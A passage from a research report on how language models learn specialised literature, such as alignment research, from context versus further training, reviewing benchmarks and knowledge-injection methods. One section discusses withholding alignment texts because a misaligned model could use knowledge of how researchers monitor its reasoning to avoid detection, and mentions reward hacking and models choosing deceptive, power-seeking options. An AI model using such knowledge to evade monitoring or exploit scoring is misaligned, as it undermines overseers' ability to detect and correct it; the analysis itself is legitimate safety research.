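The filtered models knew far less about the subject than the unfiltered one. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests, which did not show the answer options side by side. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall noticeably. Extensive further training on the missing subject restored only part of the knowledge.

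O'Brien and colleagues then tested how much knowledge the filtered models could recover from context. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the subject. An expert should be able to answer the questions without help, while someone outside the field should find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the abstract was in their input.

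This is the best available evidence that a model with ordinary training can make up for a subject largely missing from that training by reading the right text. It supports the more hopeful interpretation of Singh and colleagues' results, that retrieval fails in undertrained models because they read poorly in general.

The test was easy, however. Each question came with the one abstract that answered it, so the models didn't have to find sources or combine them. The researchers had also asked for questions that anyone could answer from the abstract, so the questions tested recall. And the filtered models had still trained on a lot of related science, which must have helped them follow the abstracts. The more unusual arguments in alignment research have less related material, and no comparable test shows how well a model follows such arguments when they were left out of its training.

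O'Brien and colleagues considered the recovery a weakness in the safeguard, since anyone who can find the hazardous text can give it to the model. They noted that it could also help companies that keep control of their models. Such a company could leave a subject out of training and let the model search a separate collection on that subject only when working for trusted users.

### Leaving alignment texts out on purpose

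Some people concerned with AI safety want developers to treat part of the alignment literature in this way. One proposal would remove LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv's machine learning papers from pretraining data, although its author expected a finer selection in practice. These texts describe how models work internally and how researchers try to catch models that misbehave, knowledge that a misaligned model could use to avoid detection. The author thought that removing it might make models considerably safer with almost no loss of general ability.

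Others point out that the same texts could make models better at alignment research, and that models without them would give worse advice to governments and the public about AI risks. A less obvious objection is that the texts may help when training accidentally rewards bad behaviour, for example when a model gets a high score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring (reward hacking). A model trained on texts about reward hacking may treat such an episode as a known fault and correct for it, while a model trained without them may draw worse conclusions about how it should behave.

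Selective removal seems technically feasible. Anthropic used a classifier to filter harmful information out of pretraining data and found that models trained on the remaining data knew less of that information without otherwise losing ability. O'Brien and colleagues later filtered out texts about how an AI system could subvert safety measures, and report that this greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subversion while preserving their general knowledge of machine learning.

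A second argument for removal is that models may imitate what they read about AI. If most AI systems in the training data deceive people and seize power, a model may learn that AI assistants act this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models with 6.9 billion parameters 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any training as assistants. The researchers based one group of scenarios on articles and similar sources and the other on textbooks, and they wrote synthetic documents to match only the first group.

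| Training data | Article scenarios (%) | Textbook scenarios (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of technical alignment papers from that of films or newspaper articles. The filter removed over 9% of the pretraining data, or about 46 billion tokens, including news, general discussion and science fiction about hostile machines. Even if the removed text had included the entire alignment dataset, that dataset would have made up only about a quarter of one percent of it.

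The other two rows further weaken the case for removal. Adding billions of tokens about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points in one group of scenarios and not at all in the other. After further training as an assistant, that model chose misaligned options less often than the unfiltered one. Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing text, and it let the developers keep everything else. The benefit lasted through assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples then chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The scenarios were simple choices between two answers, and models this small cannot carry out complex deception, so the experiment may not predict how frontier models would act.

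Tice and colleagues conclude that developers do not obviously need to filter out text about alignment in general, but they see a possible case for withholding certain details, such as how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use these to infer when someone is watching. If developers withheld those details, a research agent working on monitoring would depend on its context for the papers it needed most. The results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the agent could read these papers at least well enough to report their contents. But while the papers were in its context window, the agent would also have the information the filter was meant to withhold.

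## Whether models can apply concepts they meet only in context

The filtered models in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues could find every answer in the abstract they were given. Applying a concept is harder, because the model has to use it in a case that the text never mentions. Researchers have tested this with invented laws, obscure programming languages and a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Like alignment research, these subjects make up little or none of a model's training text, but they allow tasks whose answers a grader can check, which much of alignment research does not.

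### New knowledge supplied in full

The broadest of these tests is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Tencent and Fudan University. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some contexts are invented, such as the laws and precedents of a fictional country. Others alter real material or draw on recent and specialised work that models are unlikely to know. Each context contains all the new knowledge its tasks require, so models don't need to search for it. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

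With the contexts in their input, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Scores fell as inputs got longer, but length can't be the main problem because the average input was only 10,400 tokens, about the length of one research paper. The table shows the results by kind of task.

| Kind of task | What the context supplies | GPT-5.1 (%) | Average of ten models (%) |
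| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain knowledge | Specialist knowledge, such as a fictional legal system | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| Rule systems | A new game, mathematical formalism or programming language | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| Procedures | Manuals and workflows | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental data, observations or a simulated environment | 18.1 | 11.7 |

The more detailed results only partly support Dou and colleagues' conclusion from the last row that models have particular trouble inferring laws from data. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score, but 16.8% of those with observational records. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the tasks set in a simulated environment, but acting inside a simulation requires keeping track of a changing situation, which is a different skill from discovering a law.

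Comparing two sets of legal tasks tells us more about research. In one set, the model has to find the provision that covers a case in a body of regulations and apply it. Every model solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. In the other set, the model has to give advice on a complicated situation, which requires deciding first which facts and principles matter. Models did much worse at this, in one case by more than 25 points. Designing the test for goal misgeneralization in the complaints assistant is more like giving legal advice, because no alignment paper contains a rule about refunds that the model could find and apply.

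Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context and 61.5% misused it. Misuse was the more common error for seven of the ten models. Stronger models ignored less of the context but misused it about as often as weaker ones did. Better search or larger context windows would do little about misuse, since the model already had the relevant text and was using it.

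In one task, a model had to write a delivery drone's instructions from the documentation of an invented control system. The user asked it to skip the safety checks by calling a function that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the function wasn't in the documentation and refused, but its safe alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

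### The effect of all-or-nothing grading

Gemini's answer met two of its four grading criteria and earned nothing. CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion the experts wrote for it, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, it would solve a task with n criteria with probability

P(solved) = pⁿ

On a task with the average number of criteria, GPT-5.1's score would correspond to meeting each criterion about 92% of the time. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time would still meet all of them on only 43% of such tasks.

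Results for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, cast doubt on that calculation, which implies that most failures are near misses. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists a system that combined this model with the recursive method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab and an addition called PEEK. The system met 63.4% of the criteria and solved 26% of the tasks. If it had met each criterion independently, it would have solved about one task in 2,000. So the criteria it met were clustered, with some tasks entirely right and others badly wrong. If the 63.4% gives every task equal weight, the failed answers met only about half of their criteria on average.

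The 26% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 23.7%. Every solve rate on Wizwand's page is a multiple of two percent, which suggests a sample of about 50 tasks.

Strict grading also tests two skills at once: applying a concept and following formatting instructions. Between 33% and 46% of failed answers, depending on the model, broke a formatting instruction, so an answer could apply a concept correctly and still fail because of its layout. For alignment experiments, it is reasonable to be strict about substance, because a missing control can make a whole result useless in a way that a badly laid out table can't.

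GPT-5.1 itself did the grading. Its grades matched those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of them found the grading more than 90% accurate. If these figures refer to whole tasks, they are less reassuring than they seem, because a grader that rejected every answer would be right more than 80% of the time.

All ten models date from 2025, so their scores do not show how well current models apply new knowledge. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes newer results for a related skill, from HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in which agents must follow long company policies while using a firm's software tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. These results are only a rough guide, because company policies are more familiar than the laws of a fictional country and Surge AI sells training data to AI developers.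 Still, they give some reason to think that applying a supplied document remains hard for the best models.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner test because a researcher can keep the problem the same and change only the language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 short problems, from adding two integers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python.

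The models then attempted the same problems in five languages that programmers invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. Shakespeare programs look like plays. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 685,000 projects are tagged Python, 2,028 are tagged Brainfuck and 11 are tagged Shakespeare.

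With a language's full documentation in the input, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the five languages. Sharma and Chopra report that three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points, and their scores for individual models and languages imply an even smaller gain of five more solutions in 2,000 attempts. The highest score in the study was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. The model needed more than documentation to reach that score. It received the output from running its code and could revise its answer over up to five rounds. All the problems solved in the study were among the 20 easiest.

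The type of failure varied by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, but many did the wrong thing. Often the model had identified the right algorithm but made a mistake in translating it, such as moving one memory cell too far.

Rarity explains only part of this, because the inventors of these languages set out to make them hard to use. Most people would struggle to write Brainfuck even with a manual. In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. Sharma and Chopra think those examples worked because the models could reuse what they knew about Python. The languages in EsoLang-Bench work so differently from Python that a few examples don't give a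 model anything similar to reuse.

### What an interpreter adds

Three months later, results for the same languages looked very different. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the problems to coding agents, which could edit files, run programs without limit and keep their work from one problem to the next. An agent could submit three attempts at each problem and was told only how many of six hidden tests each attempt had passed. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. These averages cover four languages because the researchers dropped Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow.

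The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, a method known as metaprogramming. For example, to add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program whose output, 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse its arithmetic routines instead of keeping track of every position itself, as it had to in raw Brainfuck.

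The researchers also ran a version in which they forbade this method. The table combines results from both studies to compare how different kinds of help affected GPT-5.4's performance on Brainfuck.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Problems solved out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Documentation | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 5 |
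| An agent's tools, but no programs that generate Brainfuck | 29 |
| An agent's tools, including programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because they come from the same study and differ only in whether the agent could use a generator. The increase from 5 to 29 could have several causes, including unlimited test runs, stored work and the agent software. More detailed feedback on the official tests was not a cause, because the agents saw only a count of passes, while the model in the earlier study saw the correct output.

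Writing the generator in a familiar language helped even when that language wasn't Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 64 with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, but only 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

In Whitespace, by contrast, GPT-5.4 went from 0% in the first study to 100% as an agent, and forbidding generators barely changed the results, according to the online summary by Sharma and colleagues. An interpreter and room to experiment seem to have been enough. That makes sense because the earlier programs had failed by breaking the language's rules, and an interpreter immediately rejects such programs.

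Not every agent could use the feedback. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs per problem from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost nothing in Brainfuck or Befunge-98 no matter how many runs it had.

### Advice, code and examples

If strong agents succeed because they have found a good method, weaker agents might succeed too if given a description of it. Sharma and colleagues tried this with written advice based mainly on Opus 4.6's work. The advice was to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it by hand. In a second version, agents also received a small library of working code for building generators, which contained no solutions to the problems.

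| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The figures are problems solved out of 80. Sharma and colleagues infer that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini struggled mainly because they had trouble building the code to carry out the idea, not because they lacked the idea. But these results don't show that models learn better from code than from prose, because a library conveys knowledge but also does some of the work, such as deciding where in memory to keep each number.

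In alignment research, a paper's description of its method resembles the advice, and the code behind its experiments resembles the library. A datastore of papers and forum posts supplies only the descriptions, so a team that wants an agent to adapt a published experiment should probably give it the code as well.

Written advice can still help when a model has to work from a dense document. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set up a loop of language models to prepare for CL-bench. One model wrote practice tasks and grading criteria from a context, another attempted the tasks, and a third graded the attempts. Other models turned the failures into short notes on the rules and procedures in the context. Adding the notes to the input raised the share of the benchmark that GPT-5.1 solved from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1's share from 11.1% to 16.5%.

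CL-bench tasks have no equivalent of an interpreter, so Si and colleagues designed the loop to use practice tasks as a substitute. Over successive rounds, the practice tasks drifted towards extreme cases, and the notes became too specific to those cases. The researchers therefore tested each round's notes on a few tasks from across the rounds and kept the set that did best. The gains of about five points are small compared with what agents gained from an interpreter.

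An older dispute is about whether models learn from explanations at all, or mostly from examples. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored translations with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation and, unlike CL-bench, gives partial credit.

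The best model scored 44.7 when translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. This challenged the earlier impression that a model could learn a language from a description of it. An ordinary translation model trained on translated sentences did about as well as a language model given the grammar book. Grammatical information did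 help with tasks about the grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

*Read it in Two Steps* (2025), a study of Zhuang, a language of southern China, suggests one reason explanations help so little with translation. Models often failed to find the grammar rule needed for a sentence. When given the right rule, they could apply it if it was simple but had trouble if it was complex. Rewriting the rules as short program functions helped the models find and apply them.

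Definitions and arguments in the alignment literature correspond to the grammar, and worked experiments to the translated sentences. If the comparison holds, a reading list for the complaints assistant's test should include several complete experiments with their controls, which would be more useful than papers that define and debate goal misgeneralization.

### Familiar skills and feedback

Examples accounted for almost all of the improvement in Kalamang but gave almost no help in Brainfuck. One explanation is that text in context works well when it connects new material to skills the model learned in training, and when the model can test its attempts. Each translated sentence connects Kalamang to English, in which models are already fluent. The three example Brainfuck programs don't connect Brainfuck to Python, so the strongest agents made that connection themselves by writing Python programs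 that generate Brainfuck code.

The experiment that forbade generators is the best test of the first condition. It removed the connection but kept the interpreter, and the number of problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. The evidence on feedback is less direct. More test runs helped Opus 4.6, but no agent in the study had to write a generator without any test runs, so it is unclear how much a familiar language would have helped without feedback.

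Meeting both conditions is not enough for a weak model. Haiku 4.5 had Python, an interpreter, written advice and the code library, but solved only 7 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. Shao and colleagues' results with the Pythia models suggest the same.

Researchers can also too easily decide what counts as a connection after seeing the results. Brainfuck needs only counting and loops, which are common in every model's training data, so someone who expected success could have called it familiar. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers rated how close each new subject was to known ones before testing any models.

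CL-bench's legal advice tasks also fit it poorly. They use ordinary language and require familiar kinds of reasoning about evidence and responsibility, yet models did badly on them. The lack of feedback may be the reason, or it may be hard to work out which principles apply to a messy situation even when the material is familiar. The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Which alignment tasks meet the conditions

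None of these experiments used alignment papers, so applying their results to alignment research is an inference. Most alignment tasks probably meet the first condition, because most alignment concepts combine ordinary ideas, but the tasks differ widely in how much feedback they offer.

Tasks that adapt a published technique, such as an unlearning method, to a new model meet both conditions best. The work is mostly Python and ordinary machine learning. Faulty code often crashes, and a benchmark gives a score within hours. An agent with the paper and its code could work much as the coding agents did. But an unlearning method could score well because the model no longer states the knowledge when asked the benchmark's questions, even though it would still reveal that knowledge if asked differently.

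An agent designing the complaints assistant's test would have no ready-made feedback, but it could create some. It could train one small assistant to solve customers' problems and another to please customers, then check whether the test distinguishes them. It could train a third to pursue the right goal but be bad at recognising dangerous heaters, and check that the control detects the missing skill. If the test failed on any of these, the agent could revise the design and try again. Success would show only that the test works on goals the agent had thought of, and the real assistant might have learned a different one.

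Formal work on alignment gets reliable feedback on part of the task. Suppose a model reads a paper's mathematical definition of deception and tries to extend it to systems with several agents. Proof-checking software can establish whether a theorem follows from the extended definition, but not whether the definition captures what people mean by deception, which is often the harder question.

Threat models and plans for overseeing AI systems are the least likely to meet the second condition. They are usually in plain English and easy for a model to read, but whether a plan works may become clear only years later, or only after a disaster. A model could write its own practice questions, as in the loop by Si and colleagues, or ask other models for criticism, but those models would have the same gaps in their training. A model given the literature in context could easily write a fluent argument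 that uses every term correctly but applies the wrong concept to the case.

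## Training a finished model on the small literature instead

Retrieval and long context leave a model's weights unchanged, so the model needs the papers in its context window again for every task. A developer could instead train a finished model further on the alignment literature, so that it can use the ideas without having the papers in context. This is called continued pretraining, and it uses the same procedure as ordinary pretraining. Unlike pasting papers into a model's input, which anyone can do, it requires access to the weights.

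### Why a small corpus teaches so little

Continued pretraining has worked in medicine, law, mathematics and programming, where developers had plenty of text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists projects that used between 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. The current alignment dataset has 118 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the smallest amount listed.

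Yang and colleagues write that a model needs to see a fact stated in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it, while a small corpus states each fact in only a few. They give the example of linear algebra, which models learn easily because it appears in lecture notes, forum answers and code. A new result in alignment may appear in one paper and one forum post.

Training on the same papers many times doesn't supply the missing variety. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that the model's error on unseen text from the same field falls at first and then rises, because the model is memorising its examples (overfitting), and that the model also forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) saw the error start to rise after about five passes through collections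 of 300 million tokens.

The usual remedy is to mix in general text. The program draws each training example from the general data with probability p and from the small corpus with probability 1 − p. This slows overfitting and forgetting, but the small corpus still contains the same few wordings.

When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B directly on a corpus of 1.3 million tokens, it answered questions about those texts less accurately than before. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports a marginal improvement from continued pretraining alone on more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, each of which required combining several facts.

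### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues' solution is to have a language model turn the small corpus into a large one before training. Their program, EntiGraph, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, which are the people, places and concepts that matter in it.
2. For pairs and groups of three entities, the model reads the document again and writes a new text about how they are related.
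3. The developer continues the target model's pretraining on these texts, mixed with some general text.

A paper with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it can yield more than a thousand different texts. For a paper on goal misgeneralization, one text might explain how the control for lost skill relates to the proxy goal, and another how the proxy goal relates to the training environment.

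The test corpus was QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books. GPT-4 Turbo expanded the corpus 350-fold, from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Training on the expanded text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%, with no documents in its input. Retrieval alone gave 60.4%, so training achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Using both gave 62.6%. Retrieval was a strong baseline here because the search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions.

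Simple paraphrases helped much less than texts about relations. Yang and colleagues explain why with a model in which training only memorises the relations a text states. If one passage relates A to B and another relates B to C, a model trained on the originals may never learn how A relates to C. A synthetic text about A and C fills the gap. After t synthetic texts, the share of relations the model knows is roughly

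Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of relations stated outright in the source, and C is the additional share a reader could deduce by combining those. The deducible relations are grouped by how easily they come up. μ(k) is the size of group k, and a_k is the chance that one new text reveals a given relation in that group. As the number of new texts, t, grows, each (1 − a_k)^t shrinks towards zero, so knowledge levels off at p + C. In this model, more text can only bring out what the papers already imply.

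The actual texts may have included background that GPT-4 Turbo added, since it was much stronger than the model trained on them. EntiGraph also never combined entities from two different articles in one text. A developer using it for alignment would probably want to change that, because the link between an experiment and a later criticism of it is often the most useful thing to know.

### Active Reading and mixed training

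*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes Active Reading, a method developed at Meta that lets the model choose how to study. The model proposes strategies for each document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing an analogy or testing itself. It then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training data. The table shows accuracy after training Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words produced by each method.

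| What the model had | Questions about Wikipedia articles (%) | Questions about financial reports (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Training with Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No further training, but the right documents in context | 65.9 | 44.4 |

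On the Wikipedia questions, which ask for single obscure facts, training the model worked as well as giving it the documents. Training did much worse on the financial reports, where many questions also require calculation or other reasoning. The last row comes from a small model that is poor at using text it is given. A 70-billion-parameter model with the documents scored 90.6% on the Wikipedia questions and 57.4% on the financial reports.

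Lin and colleagues also found that recall dropped substantially when they added 4 or 16 times as many other articles to the training set. A much higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and a larger share of general text restored recall. They then trained the model on a trillion tokens generated from all six million Wikipedia articles, which raised its SimpleQA score from 7.3% to 23.5%. That was higher than the score of Llama's 405-billion-parameter model, but far below the 66% reached using only the relevant articles.

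The 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly better from texts it wrote itself than from texts written by the 70-billion-parameter model. A developer may therefore not need a stronger model as a teacher, which is encouraging for frontier developers because they don't have one.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that with EntiGraph, Active Reading and two other methods, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval. Accuracy kept rising with an equal mix of generated documents and generated questions with explained answers. Generating documents that focus on a particular question also kept it rising. Training on questions about an unrelated set of medical records helped a model learn the QuALITY texts too, which suggests that questions partly teach a model how to recall what it has stored.

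The table compares training and retrieval for EntiGraph and the mixed method. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | Training only | Retrieval only | Both | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 62.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 | Han and colleagues |
| QuALITY, Qwen3 8B | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 | Han and colleagues |
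| Medical records, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 | Han and colleagues |
| Medical records, Qwen3 8B | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 | Han and colleagues |
| Financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 | Han and colleagues |
| Financial reports, Qwen3 8B | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | Han and colleagues |

Training beat retrieval in five of Han and colleagues' six comparisons, and combining the two worked best in all six. But retrieval gave the model only eight passages, so these results don't show that training beats reading whole documents. The models were also small, and almost all the questions were about the contents of particular texts.

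### Between weights and context

Context distillation is one way to keep a text out of the input without retraining the whole model on it. It trains a model to behave without the text as it would with it. For a text c and a question x, training brings the predictions of the model being trained (the student), p_θ(y | x), as close as possible to those of the original model with c in its context, p_θ₀(y | c, x). The student therefore learns from the answers the text would have led to, without having to predict the text itself.

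The training method seems to matter. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think* (2026) tested writing facts into models' weights while the models were in use. The weights picked up the format of the facts, and the models' reasoning got worse at every training strength tested. But when a conclusion was distilled into a small add-on to the weights, the model did as well as it did with the conclusion in its context, and its reasoning stayed intact.

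A 2025 paper by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues applies the same idea to the key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results of reading a text. A developer trains a much smaller cache, called a Cartridge, to replace the full one. The model generates conversations about the document, and training adjusts the Cartridge until the model answers as it would with the full document. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that this matched keeping the full document in context on difficult long-context tests, with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the throughput. At that ratio, a 240-gigabyte cache for a million tokens would shrink to about 6 gigabytes. Training a Cartridge only to predict the document's text did not match having the full document in context, much as plain continued pretraining falls short.

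A developer has to train each Cartridge, and the training is worthwhile only if many people ask about the same documents. It might be worthwhile for a standard alignment reading list, but it wouldn't be for ten papers that one agent needs for one afternoon.

Document adapters store each document as a small change to the model's weights. A low-rank adapter replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 2, B and A together have 16,384 numbers, about a thousandth as many as W. In parametric retrieval, a search finds relevant documents, and the program adds their adapters to the model instead of putting their text in the model's input. One version trains every adapter in advance on paraphrases of its document and questions about it. Another uses a separate network to generate an adapter directly from a document.

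Early studies found that parametric retrieval outperformed ordinary retrieval. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) showed that the scoring favoured it, because those studies used F1, which penalises extra words, and models with adapters give short answers. In one example, a correct but detailed answer from ordinary retrieval scored 0.33, while a terse one from the adapter scored 1.0. When Tang and colleagues counted any response that contained the right answer as correct, models with adapters no longer consistently did better.

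Adapters alone did much worse than text on questions that required combining several passages. But they made the model less sensitive to irrelevant search results, and combining them with text worked best. The savings are also smaller than they first seem, because adapters take more storage than text. A rank-2 adapter for the main feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B takes up about 7 megabytes, while a 12,000-token paper is about 50 kilobytes of text.

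Merging is another weakness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that accuracy often fell as they merged more adapters, up to ten. They suspect that each adapter learns how to answer questions as well as what its document contains, so merging adds the question-answering part many times over. Results were steadier when they trained one shared adapter for the task and kept the document adapters separate from it, though ordinary retrieval was still competitive in some tests. Document adapters look like a poor choice for designing the test for goal misgeneralization in the complaints assistant, because that would require combining at least five passages.

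### The same facts, trained or shown

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. For a cleaner test, researchers can give a model the same facts either through further training (fine-tuning) or in its context.

The best-known difference between training a model on a statement and giving it the statement in context concerns reversed relations. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a version of GPT-3 trained on descriptions of invented people in one order got 0% right when asked in the other order. For example, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" could fail to name the director of that film. When a statement was in context instead, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

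This failure is worrying for anyone applying a literature. A paper usually introduces a term and then describes it, but a researcher with a new problem starts with the description, such as an assistant that pleases customers instead of helping them, and needs the term. A model trained on a few papers might define goal misgeneralization correctly and still not recognise a case of it.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning more broadly. They built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the real words with invented ones, so that pretraining could not help. For example, the training texts might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. They then tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could conclude that gruds are rony.

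The model generalised better to reversals and such two-step deductions when it had the texts in context than when it was trained on them. The advantage was large in the simplest tests and moderate in the richer set, where the trained model could also use related facts to reach an answer. Context hardly helped when the texts stated only one fact about a category.

Lampinen and colleagues then had the model draw inferences from the facts in context and added those inferences to the training data. With these additions, training often matched or beat giving the model the facts in context. Like EntiGraph's texts, the added sentences stated what the originals only implied, without adding new information. The main experiments used one model and nonsense words, and the nonsense words may have made the context harder to use.

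Studies of two-step questions have found similar results. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

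One possible cause is that a model uses its layers in a fixed order. It has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace, or the first answer comes too late for the second lookup. Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on each kind, but this did not help. The models did succeed when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one fact came from pretraining.

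Models seem to learn to combine facts this way in pretraining only for subjects whose facts they have seen combined. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that a model failed to answer two-step questions immediately even when it recalled the single facts with 97% accuracy. Adding texts that combined facts about some people let the model answer new questions about those people, but never about anyone else. *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions about real-world facts without written reasoning. This may be because famous subjects appear in many texts that combine facts about them.

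Models can also fail to reason from facts in their context. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters barely beat guessing when they had to answer a two-step question about birth years immediately, although the prompt contained every fact they needed.

Current research agents write out their reasoning, so these failures affect them less than the chance-level scores suggest. But a model can write down an intermediate step only if something in the task prompts it. If a definition and a later objection to it are both in the context window, the model at least has access to both.

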